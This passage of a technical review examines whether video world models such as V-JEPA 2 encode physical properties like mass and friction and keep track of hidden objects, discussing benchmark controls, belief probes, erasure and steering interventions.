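| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 0.474 | 7.1 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 0.477 | 8.5 |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 0.470 | 13.2 |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 0.472 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 0.476 | 13.5 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 19.6 |

The last column comes from a more practical test. The researchers used the regression to calculate the puck speed needed to reach a goal distance, then ran the collision in the simulator. The median miss was 2.8 millimetres with the true mass and friction as input. It was 19.0 millimetres when the regression used no information about the box, so the untrained network's features were of no use for this task in the varied scene.

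### Why a fixed camera gives the answer away

In the fixed scene, calibration clips from the right box raise R² by about 0.50 for every representation, and swapping in clips from the wrong box removes the gain. This control shows that the regression uses evidence about the particular box. However, the best video encoder and an untrained network score almost the same.

As with the ball in the row of ten pixels, a weighted sum of pixels from a fixed camera can measure how far the box went. An untrained network scrambles the pixels the same way every time and loses little of the information, so the regression only has to learn, from well over a thousand examples, which scrambled pattern goes with which distance.

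When the camera changes from clip to clip, the same slide produces a different pattern each time, which may resemble the pattern from a different slide. A useful representation has to vary with the box's movement but not with the viewpoint, lighting or clutter. The untrained network's features vary with all of these alike, so its R² falls to 0.476, no higher than with the wrong box's clips.

The physics and the regression are the same in both scenes, so the difference between V-JEPA 2 and the untrained network in the varied scene is good evidence that V-JEPA 2 gained something from training. V-JEPA 2 kept its advantage when the regression had only 75 training episodes. Its R² was 0.716, compared with 0.595 for frame differences, 0.405 for VideoMAE and 0.017 for the untrained network.

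Kaszyński found a similar advantage in simulated collisions between two identical-looking spheres. Networks trained on V-JEPA 2's features compared the hidden mass ratios and elasticities of two collisions with 88.0 per cent accuracy, versus 78.7 per cent with DINOv2's features. A DINOv2 model as large as V-JEPA 2 did no better. This comparison has no raw-pixel or untrained baseline, so it is weaker evidence than CALIPER.

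### How much better than subtracting frames?

Frame differences, which involve no learning, did better than every encoder except V-JEPA 2 in the varied scene. Mehta and Baviskar did not expect this. They suspect that the camera changes were small enough for a difference image of only 32 by 32 pixels to show roughly where the box had moved, but they haven't tested larger changes.

The varied scene also favours subtraction. The camera changes between clips but stays still during each one, so subtracting frames removes everything that doesn't move, including the floor and most effects of the lighting, and leaves mostly the puck and the box. If the camera moved during the clip, subtraction would no longer isolate them. V-JEPA 2's lead might then be much larger, or it might shrink if V-JEPA 2's features are sensitive to camera movement.

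V-JEPA 2's lead over frame differences is small in R² but not negligible. V-JEPA 2 leaves 2.6 per cent of the variation in distance unexplained, compared with 5.6 per cent for frame differences. In the practical test, the typical miss is 1.2 millimetres larger with V-JEPA 2 than with the true mass and friction, and 2.9 millimetres larger with frame differences.

Raw pixels also did better than the three image encoders, which is some reason for caution about the encoders' low scores. The regression received each frame's pixels separately but the image encoders' features averaged over frames, which mixes the beginning of a slide with its end. Some of the gap between image and video encoders may therefore come from the averaging and not from what the networks learned.

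### Distance slid instead of mass

A high score on CALIPER doesn't require a representation of mass or friction. In an idealised head-on collision, a puck of mass M and speed v launches a box of mass m at a speed of

u = v · (1 + e) · M / (M + m),

where e is the elasticity of the collision. The box then slides a distance of

d = u² / (2μg),

where μ is its friction coefficient. The box's mass and friction affect d only through a factor that is the same in every collision with that box. If the box slid 5 centimetres when the puck hit it at 0.45 metres per second, then at 0.60 it will slide 5 × (0.60/0.45)² = 8.9 centimetres. The regression can make this prediction from the puck's speed and the distance in a calibration clip, without estimating mass or friction.

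Boxes with quite different masses and friction coefficients can have the same factor. Suppose the puck launches a light box with a friction coefficient of 0.27 at 0.6 metres per second, and a heavier box with a coefficient of 0.12 at 0.4 metres per second. Both slide 6.8 centimetres. If the puck comes in faster, both launch speeds rise by the same proportion and the distances stay equal, so a model that can't tell the boxes apart will still predict both distances correctly.

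Mehta and Baviskar conclude that the regression probably relies on the distance slid, not on mass and friction as separate values. Using a heavier puck in the last collision than in the calibration clips could test this. The heavier box would gain more launch speed than the light one, so the two would slide different distances. Predicting those distances would require separating mass from friction.

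The two boxes in the example move differently because of their mass and friction. The light box stops after 0.23 seconds and the heavier one after 0.34, so a probe could distinguish them by how quickly they slow down. In the fixed scene, probes on V-JEPA 2's features reached an R² of 0.965 for mass and 0.904 for friction. Probes on raw pixels scored higher (0.983 and 0.940), as did probes on frame differences (0.986 and 0.963). Both properties can be decoded from V-JEPA 2's features, but these scores are not evidence that the model learned to represent them.

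Jin and Chou (2026), in *IMPULSE*, give a more general reason to doubt that prediction requires separate physical properties. They simulated T-shaped blocks that look identical but differ in inertia, elasticity and friction. They then trained a small predictor to estimate V-JEPA 2's features of the scene one second after the start of a push. Because the blocks look identical, their properties affect the features only through the block's motion. Knowing these properties therefore can't help an ideal predictor more than knowing the block's future pose. Giving the trained predictor the true properties reduced its error by 22.9 per cent, and giving it the future pose reduced the error by 28.5 per cent.

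When Jin and Chou gave the predictor a summary of three earlier test pushes, its error fell by 11.6 to 12.8 per cent. To compute the summary, they estimated the block's inertia, elasticity and friction and worked out how it would respond to a push. The raw measurements of the three pushes helped about as much, so the predictor didn't need this step. However, the predictor received the pushes as tracked positions, so the experiment doesn't test whether V-JEPA 2 can infer such properties from video. *IMPULSE* also uses a model whose features were already fixed, whereas *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) looks for mass, drag and stiffness in models trained from scratch.

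### Joining frames instead of averaging them

The friction probe's score in CALIPER depends heavily on how researchers combine an image encoder's features from each frame into one list of numbers for the clip, a choice that papers rarely report. On the same untrained network, averaging the features over the frames gave an R² of 0.361, while joining them end to end gave 0.672.

Friction affects how quickly a sliding box slows down, and averaging the frames discards much of the timing needed to estimate this. A probe that receives the frames separately can estimate the slowdown by comparing the box's position early and late in the slide. The untrained network contributes no knowledge of friction in either case. It passes on the box's position, and keeping the frames separate preserves the time of each position.

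Whether frames are averaged or joined even changes the ranking. VC-1's friction score was 0.390 with averaged frames, higher than the untrained network's. With joined frames it rose to 0.633, but the untrained network scored higher still. The untrained network's accuracy in predicting the slide did not change. Punzo and colleagues reached a related conclusion about plausibility, which seemed to depend more on the benchmark and the readout than on the model's size or training.

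### When erasing mass costs nothing

A probe score can't establish that a prediction depends on mass, so Mehta and Baviskar also tried erasure. They removed the directions that probes for mass relied on, until a new probe did no better than chance, and then fitted the regression again. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, which lowered R² by at most 0.006. The losses from erasing mass were much larger in some cases:

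| Representation | Loss in R², fixed scene | Loss in R², varied scene |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.219 | 0.333 |
| VideoMAE | 0.150 | 0.403 |
| Frame differences | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Raw pixels | 0.001 | 0.350 |
| R3M | 0.004 | 0.208 |
| Untrained network | 0.025 | 0.000 |

Mehta and Baviskar attribute the two raw-pixel results to redundancy. In the fixed scene, the pixels in every frame record the box's position, so the regression can recover from other frames the information lost by erasing one direction. Changing the camera, lighting and clutter removes this redundancy, and erasure then lowers the regression's score by 0.350.

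If this is right, the erasure in the fixed scene was incomplete. Heavier boxes slide less far, so any weighted sum of features that gives the distance also gives a rough estimate of mass. If the erasure had removed every such estimate, the regression could not have kept an R² of 0.995. The loss of 0.001 therefore suggests that information about mass survived, but doesn't show whether the prediction depends on it. The zero for the untrained network in the varied scene has a simpler cause, which is that its calibration clips weren't helping in the first place.

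Even the large losses don't show whether the regression uses mass or distance, because the two are correlated and erasing one damages the other. After losing mass in the varied scene, V-JEPA 2 still had an R² of about 0.64, compared with 0.47 without calibration clips. Mehta and Baviskar take this as evidence that the regression relies on distance. But a regression with separate values for mass and friction would also stay above 0.47 after losing mass, because it would still have friction.

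The swap and the erasure both test a regression that the researchers trained on labelled distances. CALIPER doesn't use V-JEPA 2's own predictor, so the experiments can't show that V-JEPA 2 uses information about the box when it predicts the rest of a video.

### Checks for a physics benchmark

Mehta and Baviskar propose that researchers run three inexpensive checks before they use a benchmark to compare models:

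- Simulate each physical change without any model, and publish how much it alters the outcome.
- Report the scores of an untrained network and of raw pixels next to the best model's. If they differ by only a few hundredths, the scene determines the score.
- Back up any claim that a representation *uses* a property with a swap or an erasure.

CALIPER checks outcomes because of a problem in an earlier benchmark by the same team, which changed one property of an object at a time and measured how much an encoder's features changed. The benchmark combined four tasks with five properties, and in 13 of the 20 combinations the change made practically no difference to the simulated outcome. In two of the tasks, the object simply fell, so neither its mass nor its friction mattered. For rigidity, the simulator had rejected an invalid setting and used its default, so the "rigid" and "deformable" objects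 were identical. The scores for these cases therefore could not show whether the encoders represented the property. An object's shape can cause the same problem. Surface friction barely slows a rolling ball, so CALIPER uses only boxes.

A loading failure in the same code is also a reason to include an untrained network deliberately. When the program failed to load an encoder's weights, it continued with random ones. As a result, a column of results that the researchers had attributed to a physics-aware world model came from an untrained network, and they could not have detected this from the scores.

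Zhan and colleagues' oracles serve as the first check, because they could hardly be so accurate if elasticity, viscosity and friction had no visible effect. However, PhysVid has no untrained or raw-pixel baseline, and no swap or erasure. *World Embedding Benchmark* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Liu, Yuan and colleagues used simulated videos to fit linear probes for ten quantities, including gravity and material stiffness. The probes' average normalised errors were 0.94 and 1.02 per cent for two sizes of V-JEPA 2. They take this as a sign that learning to predict video can preserve much quantitative physical information.

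But Video-CLIP-XL, a model trained to match videos with text, had a lower error of 0.81 per cent. The main results don't include raw pixels or an untrained network for comparison. Many of the videos also use colour to display a computed quantity, such as an object's speed or how far a material has moved, so a probe could get some of the answers from the colours alone. We would expect errors this small if the videos, like CALIPER's fixed scene, made the answer easy to read from almost any features.

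## What the predictor keeps of a hidden object

Friction and elasticity affect how a visible object moves, so a readout can find them in the frames. When an object is behind a screen, the frames don't show it, and a model can predict that it will come out again only by carrying information forward from the frames in which it was visible. A model can follow visible objects very well without doing this. V-JEPA 2 could lose the information in the encoder, which may leave it out of its features, or in the predictor, which may not use it when estimating the features of the hidden region. V-JEPA's high permanence scores in surprise tests can't distinguish these cases, because those tests produce one error for the whole picture.

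### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, developed a test that examines the predictor's estimate of the hidden region directly. They call it a *belief probe*, although "belief" here only means which of two possible worlds the estimate resembles more. The test has four steps:

1. A program renders two videos of a ball moving along a row. They are identical up to a certain frame, after which the ball continues in one and vanishes in the other.
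2. The encoder receives a 32-frame window that starts half a second before that frame. From that frame on, the blocks along the ball's path are missing, so the input is the same for both worlds.
3. The predictor estimates the features of the missing blocks.
4. The encoder processes both complete videos, and the researchers check which world's features the estimate is closer to.

They repeat the comparison for every pair of frames, or every 0.27 seconds, in 60 scenes that vary in ball size and clutter. The main result is the share of scenes in which the estimate is closer to the world with the ball. They also calculate how much closer it is:

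e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁.

Here ẑ is the predictor's estimate, and z_present and z_absent are the encoder's features of the two worlds. e lies between −1 and +1 and is positive when the estimate is closer to the features of the world with the ball.

Suppose the features of the two worlds are 1.000 apart. If an estimate lies 0.900 from the absent world and 0.886 from the present one, e is +0.014 and the scene counts as "present". If the distances change to 0.885 and 0.915, e is −0.030 and the scene counts as "absent". For the Huge version of V-JEPA 2, e averaged +0.014 in the first step after the ball went out of sight and −0.030 in the next, and the share of scenes that counted as present fell from 92 per cent to 0. Such a small shift can change the classification of nearly every scene if e varies little between scenes. For example, if e follows a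 bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 92 per cent of scenes are above zero when the average is +0.014, but only about one in a thousand when it is −0.030.

The fall to 0 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the estimate has lost all information about the ball. In a control with the same blocks missing but no ball in the video, e was −0.094, well below −0.030. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the estimate lies along the line from the absent world (0) to the present one (1). After 0.27 seconds it was at 0.48, compared with 0.14 in the control. After 2.93 seconds it was still at 0.33. Nobody has calibrated this scale on a model whose beliefs are known, so 0.48 may not correspond to a 48 per cent belief that the ball is there.

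### Moving and stationary balls

The table shows the percentage of scenes that count as "present", by the time since the ball was last visible:

| Ball | Version of V-JEPA 2 | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Large | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Moving | Huge | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving | Giant | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| None (control for moving) | Huge | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stationary | Large | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 |
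| Stationary | Huge | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary | Giant | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| None (control for stationary) | Huge | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |

All three versions lose a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. The first column overstates how well they do before then, because the Huge model's estimate resembles a ball in 30 or 67 per cent of scenes that never contained one.

Results are better for a stationary ball. From half a second on, it counts as present in 41 per cent of scenes on average for the Huge model, 16 per cent for Large and 13 per cent for Giant, but copying the last visible features would give 97 or 98 per cent.

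Uncertainty about the moving ball's position can't explain the loss of the ball at 0.27 seconds. The ball moves at 24 pixels per second, so by then it has travelled only about 6 pixels, less than the width of a block. Such uncertainty could matter after a second or two, even if the predictor still represents the ball as existing. V-JEPA 2's training minimises absolute errors, which makes plain background the best estimate for a block that probably doesn't contain the ball.

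How long the model keeps track of the hidden ball depends on how much of the picture it receives. V-JEPA 2's training hides about nine tenths of each clip, whereas this test leaves most of the picture visible. In a version closer to training, Xie and Alanwar showed the ball for 2.1 seconds, hid a block of the picture in every frame, and removed 90 per cent of the remaining surroundings. After the ball entered the hidden block, the Huge model's estimate of its position stayed close to the ball for 1.1 seconds, in at least 87 per cent of scenes. The Large and Giant models still lost track of it within 0.3 seconds.

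Xie and Alanwar suspect that the predictor fills a gap from its surroundings in the same frame when it can, and uses earlier frames only when it can't. Another experiment fits this explanation. They made the ball's path visible again in the last four frames, with the ball on it, so the model received frames showing the ball both before and after the gap. The share of "present" scenes changed only in the step next to the visible frames, where it rose from 0 to 15 per cent.

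These results come from one simple renderer, in which a ball moves along a single row at one speed in front of a tiled background. Each point is based on 60 scenes, so a share near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-world test on real footage of objects going out of sight.

### Present in the encoder, missing from the prediction

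The encoder doesn't seem to be the problem in these scenes. A linear probe on its features detects a visible ball with 100 per cent accuracy, even when the ball's radius is only four pixels. After an opaque box closes over the ball and moves on, a probe on the box's features alone detects whether the ball is inside, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder needs no lasting memory for this, because it processes the whole window at once, including the frames in which the ball is still visible.

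The predictor receives the encoder's features but makes little use of them. In the matching test, the box opens and the predictor must estimate what is inside. When a moving box has been closed for 0.53 seconds, the estimate is closer to a ball in 5 per cent of scenes, and when it has been closed for two seconds, in none. The encoder's own probe, applied to the predictor's estimate, detected the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays.

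The encoder's probe can work on estimated features. When a moving ball had only just gone out of sight, without a box, the probe found it in 68 per cent of estimates, and in none of the estimates for scenes without a ball. Xie and Alanwar then trained a new probe on the estimates. For the closed box, it distinguished scenes in which the ball went in from control scenes with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The predictor's output therefore depends on whether the ball went into the box, but it lacks the features of a visible ball. The predictor doesn't use the information about whether the ball went in to predict what the open box will show.

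In footage of real hands opening and closing, the encoder itself retains little information about an object once it is hidden. The researchers pasted a coin onto the open palm and trained a probe to detect it from the encoder's features for the hand. The probe was 75 to 89 per cent accurate while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 per cent accurate once the hand had closed, where chance is 50 per cent.

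### VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE predicts pixels, so Xie and Alanwar compared its reconstruction of the hidden region with the pixels of each world. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball, with a radius of 32 pixels, for 0.3 seconds, and never reconstructed the two smallest. Xie and Alanwar had to give the ball a chequered surface because VideoMAE's pixel targets discard the average colour of each patch. With a plain ball, the test result was "present" in 73 to 100 per cent of scenes even when the ball had never been visible.

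Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts video tokens in order, so the researchers can test it by comparing the probabilities it assigns. When the box opens, they calculate how much more probable the tokens with a ball are than those without. They then subtract the same measure for a control scene in which the ball leaves the picture just as the box closes. The result is in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a box that stayed in place, it averaged +20.7 nats after about one second and +18.7 after two. For a box that moved, it averaged −2.7 and −10.3. The model therefore keeps track of a ball in a stationary box, but not of a ball carried away in a moving one.

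A weaker control would have reversed the result for the moving box. Compared with a box in a scene where no ball had appeared, the moving box had a difference of +20.1 nats, which looks like memory. Cosmos seems to predict a ball somewhere in the scene after processing one, but not inside the moving box. This test used only 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on.

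### Three thousand steps of training and the IntPhys score

Xie and Alanwar next tested whether the predictor could learn containment. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the Huge model's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. After this training, the share of "present" scenes in the box test rose from at most 17 per cent to 100, whether or not the box moved. It stayed near 0 when no ball had gone in. The training and test clips come from the same renderer, so a perfect score isn't surprising. Over backgrounds from natural video, the share was 85 to 97 per cent. The experiment still shows that neither the architecture nor the encoder's features prevent the predictor from using the information.

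The same training raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. It would be natural to conclude that the benchmark had registered the new object permanence. To check, the researchers trained other predictors on the same kind of scenes without ever asking them to fill in the inside of a box. In one set of clips, objects moved normally. In another, nothing moved. In a third, every object jumped to a new random position in each frame, so that no object persisted. The last three columns give the percentage of scenes that count as "present" in the belief probe:

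| Training clips | IntPhys score | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Stationary ball | Ball in closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2 | 3 | 52 after 1.07 s | at most 17 |
| Containers | 93.3 | – | – | 100 |
| Moving objects | 94.3 | 88 | 88–100 | at most 30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 18 | 88–100 | at most 30 |
| Random jumps | 88.7 | 58 | 88–100 | at most 30 |

The predictor that learned containment didn't score higher on IntPhys than two predictors that hadn't. Training on motionless scenes raised the score as much as training on moving ones, though it left the predictor poor at retaining a moving ball while it was hidden. Training on clips with random jumps raised the score by 4.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the moving clips. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on rendered scenes in general.

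The order of these results also depends on how Xie and Alanwar score surprise. The table uses a fixed context of two frames. When they instead took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, as Garrido and colleagues did, the scores were 93.3 per cent for moving objects, 90.6 for motionless scenes and 91.0 for random jumps. This second comparison is less certain, because under their version of Garrido's rule the released model scores only 70.0 per cent, far below published scores for V-JEPA models.

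A model can also learn to keep a hidden object and get worse at IntPhys. The researchers trained the encoder and predictor on clips of real hands closing over a coin. An earlier version, which trained only the predictor, had learned to predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin was removed before the hand closed. Adding clips of removed coins and training the encoder as well corrected this error. In all eight held-out clips, the model correctly predicted whether the hand held a coin. Its IntPhys score was 27 per cent in one run and 31 per cent in another, well below chance.

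A high IntPhys score is weak evidence that a predictor keeps track of hidden objects. A model can score 75 per cent by detecting only the violations that happen in plain view, so the released model's 84.2 per cent requires less memory than it seems to. On the permanence part alone, the released model scored 80.0 per cent.

The control with random jumps also exposes a weakness in the belief probe. Those clips could not teach a predictor that a ball stays where it is, yet after training on them, its estimate contained the stationary ball in at least 88 per cent of scenes. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on their own renderer, the probe can't distinguish learned persistence from copying what was last visible.

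Training on natural video can produce similar behavior. When the researchers hid part of the picture from some frame until the end of each clip, the predictor learned to keep representing a moving ball for 1.1 seconds after it went out of sight. But at 0.8 seconds, its estimate was usually closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible.

### When the camera looks away

Generated videos often freeze hidden events too. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested nine video generators on 225 everyday processes, such as water filling a glass. A piece of cardboard, darkness or a turn of the camera hides each process partway through, and the test checks what the video shows afterwards. No generator got more than 10 per cent of the videos right. The paper also tested two of them, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, with the processes in full view. The process moved forward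 in 84.6 per cent of videos when it stayed visible, but in only 17.4 per cent when it was hidden. The models can generate these processes, so most of the failure comes from the interruption.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 23 generators on 9,600 videos. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and it should be on the bed when the camera turns back. Lu and colleagues report that objects tend to return in the state they were in when the camera turned away. A language model scores the returned object from 0 to 1 by answering questions about it. Increasing Wan 2.1 from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered this score from 0.657 to 0.621, although objects returned to view in more of the videos.

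Models did worse on events that changed an object in place, such as folding it, than on events that moved it. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, scored 0.711 for moved objects and 0.559 for objects changed in place. A record of where surfaces were can't include later changes. Lu and colleagues conclude that these models need a memory of what has happened to objects in addition to their memory of where objects are.

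Their scores are weaker evidence of forgetting than the comparison by Ma and colleagues. For 14 of the 23 models, the score for an object's state was higher after the object returned than while it was visible. This comparison is rough because the two scores cover different videos, since only 2,073 of the 9,600 showed an object leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. But it suggests that many models also got the event wrong while the object was visible. If a model did, an incorrect state on return doesn't show that it forgot anything.

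A similar problem affects a result in *WorldMemBench* (2026), by Zhou, Gao and colleagues. Of the nine models they tested, HY-WorldPlay was the best at preserving the appearance of people, objects and places when the camera returned. It scored only 0.294 out of 1 on events that should continue out of view, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the two abilities are separate. However, an event scores zero if it doesn't visibly start before the camera turns away, and HY-WorldPlay started only 19 of the 60 events. Its average on those 19 must have been about 0.294/(19/60) = 0.93. The low score therefore comes mostly from events that never began, so it is weak evidence about memory.

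The same model can also score very differently on these benchmarks. LingBot-World advanced the hidden process in 3.4 per cent of the videos that Ma and colleagues judged, but scored 0.775 for progress in Zhou and colleagues' test. The two tests use different events and different language models as judges. *World Observer* (2026) raises a more basic objection to several of these tests, including those of Ma and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. A language model can judge whether an object's return looks natural, but it can't verify where the object went while it was out of view. The belief probe avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly what each hidden region contains.

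A generator can also seem to remember an object if the object never leaves the frame. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored ten generators by multiplying the share of frames in which a detector found the returned object by the detector's average confidence. None scored above 0.6. LTX-Video's 0.330 was among the higher scores, but its camera had barely moved.

*Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) attributes part of the memory loss to the software that runs the models, because it discards their internal state between requests. This could affect interactive worlds that generate a video over many requests. It is a less likely explanation when one request produces the whole clip, and it can't explain the losses in V-JEPA 2, which occur within a single window.

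In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the generator Cosmos 3 on 1.5 million rendered clips about hidden and solid objects. In one clip, a ball lies under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable. After half a turn, the ball should be under the same cup, now at the back. The trained model's video showed the correct cup being lifted, while a video from another generator, Seedance 2.5, showed the lifting of the cup that had moved to the front. In blind comparisons by 20 people, the trained model ranked third of 14 models and first among the four that continue a clip from its last frame.

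This ranking doesn't show how much the training helped, because the comparison didn't include the same model without that training. The test clips also came from the same 150 scene designs as the training clips, so the model may have learned those scenes rather than a general rule about hidden objects. The model ranked first when a screen passed in front of stationary objects, third with containers, and eighth when objects collided.

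## Changing internal activity to test whether it is used

A probe detects a trace of a ball in a closed box in the activity of V-JEPA 2's encoder, but the predictor makes little use of it. To find out whether a model uses such a trace, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's prediction changes.

### Steering and ablation

Both kinds of intervention usually start from a probe. Take the one from the first section, which estimates a ball's speed from two features as 3a − b + 1. With a = 2 and b = 2, it gives 5 pixels per frame. Its weights, 3 and −1, define a direction in feature space. To *steer* the speed up to 6, an experimenter adds 0.3 to a, subtracts 0.1 from b, and lets the network continue from the altered features. In general,

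h′ = h + α·v,

where h is the list of features, v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. To *ablate* the speed, the experimenter removes the part of the features that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)·v.

This changes a = 2 and b = 2 to a = 0.8 and b = 2.4. The probe's estimate is now 1 for this clip and every other, so it no longer distinguishes fast balls from slow ones. Erasure repeats this step with new probes until none of them works. Mehta and Baviskar applied it to mass.

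The probe's new estimates of 6 and 1 follow from arithmetic, so it would give them even if no later layer used a or b. Steering is evidence of use only if the model's own prediction changes correctly, for example if a faster ball emerges from behind the screen sooner. Any large enough change to a network's activity will alter its output somehow, so a good experiment also tests changes of the same size in random directions.

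### Probes that point the wrong way

Steering can fail even when the model uses the quantity, because the probe may have picked a direction that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. If the directions in feature space vary independently of each other, a linear probe gives each one the weight

w = c / (s + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has no penalty, so λ is 0.

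Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance with speed of 2, so its weight is 0.5. A second direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance with speed of 0.001, so its weight is 10. Steering along this probe would push the features almost entirely in the second direction. With a penalty that makes λ/n equal to 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, and the probe points along the first direction.

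Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of famous people. They took the model's activity for someone born in the 1920s, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and checked which decade the model then predicted. The least-squares probe estimated birth years more accurately than the penalised one (squared error of 0.067 versus 0.251). But swapping along its direction left the model's squared error in decades at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and using a direction trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

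The more accurate probe was therefore worse at identifying what the model uses. Testing probes on new examples may not reveal this problem, because an irrelevant direction may correlate with the target in those examples too. In a small transformer for which the researchers could list every possible input, the least-squares probe again predicted the target most accurately, but steering along its direction was the least effective. If steering a video model along one probe's direction fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the quantity.

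### An edited board and a moved object

The best-known intervention of this kind was on a network that Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and others (2023) trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the same probes failed on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the trained network's activity until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

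The first probes had to be nonlinear. Other researchers later got linear probes to work by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses such linear probes to edit the board. Changing a square means adding a vector to the network's activity, so changing several squares at once only requires adding the sum of their vectors.

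In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) extended the method to images. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth information. Linear probes on its internal features could outline the main object and estimate each pixel's relative depth. The probes could already find the outline at the second of 15 denoising steps, when the picture still looked like noise.

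To test whether the generator used the outline, the researchers shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and adjusted the features during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. A separate program then located the object in the finished picture. They measured how well the object matched the shifted outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The median was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the intervention. Editing the depth map also worked, reducing the typical error relative to the edited map from 1.02 to 0.63.

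Both studies measured how changing internal activity affected the model's output. Position and depth in a still picture are properties of the scene, not just texture statistics, but they don't involve motion. A video model could use a scene's layout in the same way without using the velocity of the objects in it.

### Blocking attention in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues intervened on V-JEPA 2 Large by blocking some of its attention, the operation through which each patch collects information from others. In the layers of the Physics Emergence Zone, they set a patch's attention to nearby patches to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. "Nearby" could mean close in the picture, close in time, or both. They then measured how well probes could read the ball's direction and classify IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. One time step is two frames:

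| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

Blocking attention within three patches or within one time step hardly affected the readout of direction, but blocking both made it fail almost completely. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to compute direction.

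Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local processing. Both scores fall in every condition, but not in proportion. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance, while direction stayed at 0.83. Blocking three patches and one time step almost removed direction, yet plausibility was ten points higher than when three time steps were blocked. If the plausibility readout relied mainly on the readable direction, plausibility should have fallen more when direction was lost. This is some evidence against reuse, and better evidence than the angles between the probes' subspaces, because blocking changed the direction signal. It isn't conclusive, since many IntPhys violations don't involve an object's path, and the two scores come from different clips.

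Accuracy on photographs is a weak check that the intervention doesn't simply break the network. It was still 33.9 per cent when the researchers blocked attention within 13 patches, which leaves each patch little to attend to in a picture only 14 patches wide. Classifying photographs apparently needs hardly any of the attention in these layers. If each photograph enters the encoder as a clip of identical frames, as is usual, blocking attention to nearby moments also removes no information, because the distant frames are the same. Recognising actions would be a better control, because it requires motion but not a judgement about physics.

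All these scores come from probes. They show that the encoder needs local attention to compute direction in a form that is easy to read, but not what the network then does with that information.

### Turning the ball inside the encoder

Joseph and colleagues also tried to steer direction. They built the same kind of probe sequence they had used to count dimensions, and changed the features at layer 8 so that the probes would output 90 degrees. Without steering, the average error relative to that target was 82.9 degrees, because the clips showed balls moving in eight directions. Steering along one probe's axes had almost no effect, leaving an error of more than 80 degrees. Steering along the axes of all the probes reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees.

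The second figure is limited as evidence because the method solves for features that make those same probes read 90 degrees. A new probe trained on other clips provides a more informative test. When steering used the axes of 20 of the earlier probes, the new probe's readings differed from the target by an average of 11.9 degrees. With one to five probes, the average error stayed above 50 degrees.

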